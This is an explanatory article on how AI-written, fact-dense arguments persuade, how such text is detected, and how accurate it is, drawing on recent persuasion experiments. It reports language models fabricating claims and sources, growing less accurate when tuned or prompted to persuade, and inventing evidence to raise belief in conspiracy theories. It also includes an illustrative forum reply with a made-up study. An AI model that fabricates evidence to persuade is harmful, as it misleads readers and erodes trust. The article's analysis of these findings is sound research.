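# Fact-dense AI-written arguments in online debates: persuasion, detection and disclosure

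## Fact-dense arguments and three questions to ask of them

A fact-dense argument relies on many specific statements, such as figures, dates, events and named studies, more than on principle or personal experience. Gathering that material used to take time. A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes a fluent reply full of such details in seconds, on almost any topic, though some of them may be false. Anyone can paste the result into a comment thread. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that language models now write a growing share of social media posts, including those in political forums, and that users also summon chatbots directly into public arguments.

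New York's congestion toll is the sort of subject people argue about this way. Since January 2025 the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit, has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, $9 at peak times. The Trump administration tried to end the toll and lost in court. In November 2026 it offered $100 million in grants that other cities can use for similar schemes, a reversal that Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reported. Suppose someone on a local forum writes that the toll has done nothing but rob drivers, and another user posts this reply, which is invented for illustration:

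> So the congestion toll has done nothing but rob drivers? In its first year, 11 percent fewer vehicles entered Manhattan below 60th Street. Traffic deaths in New York fell 19 percent that year, to the lowest number ever recorded. After costs, the toll raised $900 million for transit. And the shops are fine. A 2025 study by Halvorsen and Pruitt in the Journal of Urban Toll Policy followed 1,140 stores inside the zone and found sales up 6.2 percent. Where is your evidence?

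### What the reply contains

A fact-checkable claim is one specific enough to check against evidence. "Sales up 6.2 percent" qualifies, but "the shops are fine" is too vague. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a message or conversation. The reply has fewer than ninety words and contains six claims if "fell 19 percent" and "lowest number ever recorded" count separately, as do the size of the store study and its result, or four if each pair counts as one. Researchers also have to decide where one claim ends and another begins. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), who call this measure "information density" in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had the model GPT-4o pick out the claims in each message, then asked two professional fact-checkers to count them in a sample of 198 messages. The model's counts and the fact-checkers' counts correlated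 at 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

The traffic figure is true and directly relevant to the complaint that the toll has done nothing. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the toll's first anniversary, reports an 11 percent reduction, or about 73,000 fewer vehicles a day, though the MTA has an interest in the toll's success.

The figure on deaths is a misleading true claim, an accurate statement chosen or framed so that the reader draws a false conclusion. Deaths did fall 19 percent across the city, from 253 to 205, but the toll covers only part of Manhattan. *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026), a release from the city's transportation department, NYC DOT, shows that Manhattan accounts for just 5 of the 48 fewer deaths. The Bronx had 21 fewer and Queens 17 fewer. The citywide figure could therefore lead readers to credit the toll with lives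 saved mostly in other boroughs, while the department credits street redesigns, speed cameras and police enforcement. The toll may still have improved safety. A fair writer would have used the MTA release's figure for the zone itself, where deaths were down 40 percent as of July, and noted that the numbers are small, since the whole borough had 44 deaths in 2024.

The $900 million figure is false. The MTA's preliminary figure for first-year net revenue is a little over $550 million. The store study does not exist, and neither do its authors, Halvorsen and Pruitt, or its journal. Both claims contain a fabricated detail, which is a specific claim or source with no basis, whether someone invented it on purpose or a model produced it in error. Someone who misread a real budget table would also post a wrong number, but a correction could start from the table. A fabricated source can also support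 a correct conclusion. For example, the MTA cites industry reports that retail sales in the zone did rise.

These claims take very different amounts of work to check. One search settles the traffic figure, and a second exposes the $900 million figure. Searching for the deaths figure only confirms it, so the checker has to think to look for the borough numbers. For the study, the checker has to show that it doesn't exist, and failing to find a paper is weak evidence of that when so many journals are behind paywalls.

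### Why a model produces plausible specifics

During its first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this leads to invented facts. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, but there is no such pattern for birthdays. If a person's birthday hardly ever appears in the training text, the model learns only that the answer should be a date, and it outputs one. The researchers asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but incorrect title.

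Their mathematical argument compares writing a statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. It gives a lower limit on the model's rate of error:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The sorting error rate is how often the same model misjudges statements when asked to sort an even mix of valid ones and random errors. The ratio is tiny for something like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the researchers argue that it is small after the first stage of training. So a model that cannot sort valid statements from errors will often write falsehoods, even if its training text contained none. A simpler version applies to facts without a pattern. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training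 text, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. These guesses tend to be specific ("September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn"), like the claims in a fact-dense argument.

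Models now differ a great deal in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines the other 15 therefore has a hallucination rate of 50 percent, although only 15 of its 100 responses were false. As of December 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at about 4 percent. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly. A low rate on such a test does not guarantee that a forum post is accurate, since the person who asks for the reply may choose another model or tell the model to make things up.

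### Persuasion, authorship and truth

Three questions apply to the toll reply, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To find out whether a fact-dense argument persuades people, researchers have to compare people who saw it with people who did not, because reading the text closely will not settle the question. Experiments of this kind have found that claim-rich arguments shift opinion.

Did a machine write it? Authorship detection means judging whether a machine wrote a text, regardless of whether the text is true.

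Is it true? Claim verification means judging whether what a text says is true, regardless of who wrote it.

In practice people slide from one question to another. "That's ChatGPT" is a common comeback, and it may give readers a reason to check the $900 million, but it does not show that the number is wrong. Nor does a nonexistent study prove that a machine wrote the reply, because people invent sources too. All four combinations of authorship and accuracy occur:

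| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A commuter copies the 11 percent traffic figure from the MTA's release | A commuter misremembers $550 million as $900 million |
| **Machine** | A chatbot with the MTA's release in front of it writes that the toll raised over $550 million | A chatbot produces the Halvorsen and Pruitt study |

The table sorts single claims, so one post can contain claims from more than one column. The toll reply, for example, makes two accurate claims and two inaccurate ones. Authorship can also be mixed, as when someone writes a draft and has a chatbot polish it. The misleading claim about deaths belongs in the accurate column, even though it may lead a reader to believe something false.

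Knowing who wrote a text is a poor guide to whether it is true. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims by AI persuaders, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The model rated 81 percent of them above 50. When they compared AI and human persuaders in 2026, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

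### The measures

In persuasion studies, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after they encounter an argument. A control group answers the same questions without encountering the argument. The shift, measured in percentage points (pp), is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end. If people who read the toll reply finish at 58 and the control group finishes at 50, the shift is 8 pp. The control group matters because people's answers can change when researchers ask the same question twice. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that merely talking to a chatbot could not explain the result.

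A shift of 8 pp can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 8 percent of people changed sides. Percentage-point shifts are also easy to confuse with relative figures. An argument that moves people 10 pp can correctly be described as either 2 pp or 25 percent more persuasive than one that moves them 8 pp.

The main tool for judging authorship is a detector, software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. The user picks a cut-off score and flags every text above it. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, which a moderator needs to know before deleting a comment.

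A detector's precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, depends heavily on how common machine-written text is. The detector in *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) catches 63.8 percent of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If those rates carried over to a forum with 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them machine-written, it would flag 638 machine comments and 90 human ones, a precision of 88 percent. If only 100 of the 10,000 were machine-written, the same detector would flag about 64 machine comments and 99 human ones, so most of the flagged comments would be human-written.

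AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most machine texts when its false positive rate is kept low. Creo and Ranganath compared 16 detectors on the same 5,000 texts. Their own had an AUC of 0.927, and another, MAGE, had 0.913. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, MAGE caught only 4.2 percent of the machine texts. It gave some human texts very high scores, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging 99 percent of the human texts also missed nearly all the machine texts.

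AUC also varies with the test set. Fast-DetectGPT's developers reported an AUC of 0.9887 for the detector, but Creo and Ranganath list later evaluations in which other researchers measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. The last is worse than guessing.

### Who has to judge

The opponent in the debate reads the reply most closely, probably knows the subject, and can ask questions. A request such as "Can you link the Halvorsen study?" is about the best test for a fabricated source that a forum allows. But a reply that took seconds to produce may contain four claims that take half an hour to check properly, and by then the thread may have moved on. Opponents also have a motive to call any strong reply fake.

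Silent readers see the same text, along with the votes, the other comments and whatever the account's public profile shows. They have the least reason to check anything. If the reply changes their minds, they usually leave no trace, which is one reason researchers study persuasion in experiments rather than by reading threads.

Moderators, who enforce a forum's rules, generally have more evidence. They receive complaints from users and can look through an account's other comments, often including removed ones. Twenty long, polished replies in an hour on unrelated subjects are evidence about authorship that no single comment contains. But moderators cannot watch anyone type, and the company that runs the platform normally keeps the login and network records. A suspicious posting history also doesn't help them decide whether the toll raised $900 million.

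AI detectors usually work from the text alone and typically return only a score. Creo and Ranganath object that a professor who reads "95% AI" cannot explain or defend the verdict at a hearing. A moderator facing an angry user has much the same problem. Fact-checking software checks whether claims are accurate. The search-equipped model in the 2025 experiments looked up each claim on the web, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Such a tool could well catch the $900 million claim, but it would probably pass the claim about traffic deaths, which is accurate.

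## Experiments that counted claims

Fact-checking software can also count claims, so researchers can now test across thousands of conversations whether arguments with more claims persuade more people. The largest of these tests is a set of three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, published in *Science* in December 2025.

### The 2025 experiments

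The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Between the two ratings of their agreement, participants explained their view of a political issue in writing and then chatted by text with an AI model that the researchers instructed to argue for one side. They earned their fee after two exchanges and could stop there, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

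The three experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one, so the combined number of participants was 76,977. The conversations covered 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The arguments came from 19 models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025.

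For each conversation, the researchers also picked one of eight prompts at random. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to present lots of facts and evidence. The other six prompts were for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, signs that other people agree, parliamentary debate techniques, "deep canvassing" (drawing out the person's views before arguing), and any mix of these strategies.

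GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about seven for every ten messages, so at least three messages in ten contained none. A version with web search rated each claim's accuracy and gave a brief reason, with links to any sources it had used. The average rating was 77. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. This is a generous threshold, but they got much the same results when they used the average score instead.

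The software agreed closely with the two professional fact-checkers (correlations of 0.87 for counts and 0.84 for accuracy), partly because of the sample. All 198 messages they checked came from one model, and the researchers chose them to range from no claims to ten and from wholly false to wholly true. Ordinary messages contain few claims, most of them accurate, and a high correlation is harder to get when messages vary so little. A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error, such as rating every claim ten points too high. The procedure is therefore better for comparing sets of conversations than for establishing that exactly 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

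### More claims, more persuasion

With the basic prompt, which suggested no strategy, conversations shifted opinion by 8.34 pp on average. The information prompt did best, shifting it by 10.60 pp, 27 percent more than the basic prompt. The free mix of strategies beat the basic prompt by 1.37 pp, and the debating techniques beat it by 1.26 pp. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no difference overall. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, by 0.78 and 1.53 pp. These techniques may still work when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants may see an AI as less empathetic and so respond less to stories and listening.

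Prompts that produced more claims were mostly more persuasive. The figures below come from the third experiment, which used only models from OpenAI and xAI. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so differences in the last column reflect differences in persuasion.

| What the prompt asked for | Claims per conversation | Average agreement afterwards (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 21.8 | 74.5 |
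| Any mix of strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Debating techniques | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| No particular strategy | 4.3 | 71.7 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Signs that others agree | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Moral appeals | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |

Across all three experiments, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.09 to 0.99).

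Other changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to raise the number of claims. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 pp, compared with 8.6 pp for the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. That gap is larger than the 3.2 pp their trend line predicts from a hundred times more computing power. With the information prompt, the March version made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts.

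The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would change the participant's mind most, and sent only that reply. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. It made a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tried, and 75 percent among the models that companies had trained for release.

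Personalisation mattered much less. The researchers gave the model the participant's starting score and written reasons, and in later experiments also their age, gender, education and politics. This added 0.43 pp on average, and no method added more than 1 pp. Even without such data, the model could respond to whatever the participant wrote in the chat. But someone who wants to persuade a forum's readers probably loses little by not knowing who they are.

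### The cost in accuracy

The information prompt also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62 percent of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third.

A conversation with a lower percentage of accurate claims can still contain more of them. At 25 claims per conversation and 62 percent accuracy, a participant would read 15 or 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones. At 10 claims and 78 percent, they would read about 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones. These counts are rough because the percentages are averages over conversations, but they show how someone could get more correct information from the denser conversation, along with several times as much false information.

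Training for persuasion also lowered accuracy. The March GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training was expected to be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who were initially opposed. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conversations.

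One possible explanation is that false claims persuade better than true ones, perhaps because an invented figure can be made as large as necessary. Another is that a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of those it has learned reliably and starts to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second, partly because a model they told to fabricate was no more persuasive. Guessing would also fit Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination, in which models produce a plausible, specific answer when they lack the right one.

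The trade-off does not hold everywhere. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, a much newer and larger model. Developers may therefore be able to make a model both persuasive and accurate, but increasing its persuasiveness will not by itself make it accurate.

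These figures have barely changed since Hackenburg and colleagues posted the preprint in July 2025. The accepted version reports the same effects for the information prompt, each extra claim and personalisation, and the same accuracy figures for GPT-4o. The correlation between claims and persuasion rose from 0.76 to 0.77. For the 500 most persuasive conversations, the effect on opponents went from 26.5 to 26.1 pp, the number of claims from 22.1 to 22.5, and the inaccurate share from 29.7 to 30.0 percent. The accepted version still describes the effect on opponents as 74.3 percent above the average of 15.2 pp, which matches the old figure of 26.5 pp. The new figure of 26.1 pp is about 72 percent above the average.

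### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

If information persuades, people who are good at using facts should be persuasive too. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four more experiments, with 18,978 conversations, to test whether any such people could match AI. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy questions with a person or with one of several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. All of the models had the information prompt.

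The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance against the AI. Some of the laypeople had advanced through a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations.

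| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople chosen at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did well in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a single experiment and the others from pooled data, so the rows are not exactly comparable. The debaters' improvement after coaching was small and could have been due to chance. But AI was ahead of every group, and no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

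The AI's replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and appearing in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. With these limits, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of exchanges per conversation stayed the same, so it does not explain the unrestricted AI's lead.

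Participants scored the slower AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. They also found it more human. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion. The relationship was just as close among the human groups alone.

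Most of the effect had worn off by the time the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 participants who answered 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, meaning they had not published their plan for it in advance, and the interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 pp. Even so, any lasting shift is notable after a conversation that typically took 14 minutes.

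The fourth experiment tested whether AI could get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. In this experiment, though, the researchers had asked the model for concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because an earlier study had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at moving people to political action.

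### Whether the claims do the persuading

These results fit what Hackenburg and colleagues call the "claim-density" account, that AI persuades because it puts more fact-checkable claims into a conversation. But neither set of experiments varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

The researchers assigned the information prompt at random, so the prompt must have caused the extra persuasion. It is less certain that the extra claims did, because a model with this prompt may also write longer replies, pick better arguments or cite more authorities. Slowing the AI down has the same problem, because it changed the number of words, the waiting time and the number of claims together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest. When the researchers considered claims and words together in the 2026 data, the number of claims was more closely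 associated with persuasion than the number of words was. This is some evidence that the claims mattered, although it is still a correlation.

Some of the results don't fit the explanation well. In the third of the 2025 experiments, the number of claims nearly tripled, from 4.3 to 12.0, when the model was asked to show that other people agree. At 0.30 pp per claim, this should have added about 2.3 pp, but persuasion fell by 0.9 pp. Three of the prompts in that experiment produced about 12 claims each, yet average agreement afterward differed by almost 3 points. A poll figure on public support for a policy is a fact-checkable claim, but it may not be much of a reason to support the policy.

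The other training and coaching results also suggest that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies made the open models 2.32 percentage points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would explain about a seventh of the gain. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. They still tied with the slowed-down AI, which made about 12 and should have won comfortably if only the count mattered.

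A larger number of claims could persuade people in several ways, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish among them. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader cares about. Or readers might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. For the congestion toll reply, the second possibility would mean that one well-chosen figure could produce most of the effect, while the third would mean that even the invented store study helps by making the list longer.

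*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to a direct test by changing one feature of a persuasive conversation at a time. US participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued against it. In the standard version of the first experiment, average belief fell by 10.9 points. A second experiment confirmed that the conversation about the theory caused the drop. Belief fell by 14.6 points after that conversation, but by only 1.4 points in a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

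When the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief in the theory fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model still said the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks.

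In another version, the researchers told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. The word count roughly halved, and the number of claims fell by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. (This count includes vaguer claims than the empirical ones above.) Belief fell by 13.8 points, so the shorter conversations seem to have worked at least as well as the standard ones.

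This result counts against the claim-density account but does not refute it. Only 137 people had the short conversations, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should reduce the effect by about 2.6 points. The reported interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse than the standard version to 6.9 points better, so a loss of 2.6 points looks unlikely.

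A smaller loss is still possible, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 analysis gives a reason to expect one. It used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. If going from 37 claims to 12 reduces the persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (the gap between the normal AI and the slowed-down one), then on this curve going from 26 to 18 would reduce it by about 1.5 pp. That is right at the edge of the range consistent with Costello and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough in any case, since it sets British views on policy against American conspiracy beliefs.

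In the version without facts, the researchers also removed reasoning and citations, so the result shows that evidence and argument matter together, but it cannot isolate the value of a figure or a date. Costello and colleagues suspect that having the right counterevidence matters more than having a lot of it. In their analysis of the model's messages, belief fell most where the model rebutted the participant's own claims or cited sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories made no clear difference. A conspiracy theory is also a claim about what happened, so evidence can contradict it directly. Whether drivers should pay to enter Manhattan depends partly on facts about traffic, but also on who ought to bear the cost, which statistics cannot settle.

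Lin and colleagues tested AI canvassers in the 2025 Canadian national election and the Polish presidential election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). According to Costello and colleagues, the AI was dramatically less persuasive in both countries when it could not use factual claims. This extends the finding from conspiracy theories and policy questions to the choice of a candidate, but the comparison is again between facts and no facts. There is good evidence that including facts makes an argument more persuasive, but much weaker evidence that thirty facts work better than fifteen.

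### From a conversation to a forum comment

Nearly all of these results come from private conversations, whereas a forum comment is a single block of text that most readers never answer. The closest match in the 2025 experiments is a group who read a 200-word message instead of chatting. Messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted their opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 pp, respectively. Conversations with the same models shifted opinions by 2.94 and 3.60 pp more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as 41 and 52 percent more persuasive, although 2.94 is about 48 percent of 6.1. With either model, the message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

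The advantage of conversation may also be temporary. A month later, the GPT-4o message still had an effect of 3.0 pp, and the conversation 3.2 pp. Both estimates are uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.5 pp for the message, but there is no sign that the effect of a message fades faster than that of a conversation.

In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58 to 101 percent). That message answered the reasons the participant had just given, much as a reply in a thread answers the comment above it. For the commenter, one good reply might therefore work nearly as well as a longer exchange. This may not hold for silent readers, because the reply they see answers someone else's reasons.

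The figure of 0.30 pp per claim comes from whole conversations, in which the claims arrived over several replies and the participant could object or ask questions in between, so it should not be applied to a single comment. The six claims in the toll reply might together add 1.8 pp, but these experiments did not test that.

Attention is a bigger problem. Participants were paid and had one text in front of them, while forum users skim, scroll past long comments and leave. If a reply moves people who read it properly by 6 pp, but only one visitor in ten reads it that way, the average shift among all visitors is 0.6 pp. Participants in the 2025 experiments were also not a representative sample of the UK, although weighting them to match the census for age, sex and education did not change the main results. It is harder to correct for willingness to sit through a political discussion, and Hackenburg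 and colleagues note that people who would never opt into one may respond differently.

The participants also heard only one side. In a thread, another user may point out that the $900 million figure is wrong, and readers can see that correction before they make up their minds. None of these experiments measured how much of the effect remains after a competent reply.

Human writers also have more time on a forum. In the 2026 contest, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let the human persuaders type while they waited for an answer. Someone writing a forum comment can spend an evening on it, look up the MTA's figures, and paste in links. The slowed-down AI had no advantage over well-prepared people, so there is little reason to assume that a single AI-written comment would beat a careful human one of the same length. The AI's speed matters more for the number of comments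 one person can post. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that volume may be what matters for mass persuasion, since the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness.

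## Whether false claims persuade and whether readers notice

The 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders suggests that people mostly can't tell which claims are false, so adding invented figures to an argument may not weaken it. After each conversation, participants rated their partner on whether it had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that their fact-checking software found inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

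Across the contest's 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. If false claims did not persuade, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. Thirteen groups are too few for that gap to be strong evidence on its own, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

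The correlation of 0.05 may understate how well people noticed false claims. Errors in the software's ratings would lower the correlation, though they are unlikely to hide a strong relationship, because similar software agreed well with professional fact-checkers in the 2025 study. The question was also about dishonesty, so a participant who spotted a wrong figure but took it for an honest mistake might not have reported it. People may have missed false claims partly because the AI's long, instant replies gave them less opportunity to evaluate them and think of objections.

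### Whether falsehood helps

False claims can go unnoticed without being more persuasive than true ones. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points and lowered its persuasive effect by 0.73 percentage points. The drop in persuasion could easily be due to chance (p = .157, so a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time if the instruction had no effect).

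This was a weak test, because the instruction barely changed what the model wrote. It raised the share of false claims by 2.5 percentage points, which is half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a more informative analysis across all the conditions in the three experiments. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

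If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, someone who only wants to win an argument can still gain from making things up, because it is easier. Finding a real study of shops inside the toll zone takes work, and its findings may not support the commenter's argument.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Those comparisons involve ordinary political positions, which people can support with true or false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments for conclusions that were nearly always false. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Fact-checking software classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true. A model was randomly assigned to argue for or against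 each theory, and participants then rated their belief again.

The figures below are changes from before to after the conversation. The researchers did not include a control group because chatting about something unrelated barely changes such beliefs. Claims count as false here if their accuracy was rated below 40 out of 100.

| Experiment and model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
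|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where researchers asked it to. One participant's belief that the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

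The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2. The researchers allowed all four models to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where they told it to argue in favor, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Among the other three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. The models differ in many other ways, but there is no sign in this comparison that making more false claims increases belief.

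Participants' ratings of the model do not suggest that they noticed the false claims. In the first experiment, the share of false claims was more than twice as high when the model argued for a theory as when it argued against one, but participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), more informative and about equally unbiased. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the model was disagreeing with them when it argued against the theory. A later analysis of all four experiments instead found somewhat higher ratings for the model that argued against the theories, and the paper does not explain why. The ratings are therefore unreliable evidence of which side people preferred, but the later analysis found no clear sign that the gap in ratings between the two sides depended on how much of the conversation was false.

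Some results favor the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants whom the model had misled learned of this and had a second conversation in which it rebutted its own false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant with the chemtrails theory, who took part in the second experiment, ended at 10. But readers of a comment thread rarely get corrections that are this immediate and cover every false claim.

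People were also more careful about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, even though both had raised belief by more than 20 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hold back when what they share might turn out to be false. A misleading forum reply may therefore convince more people than will repeat it.

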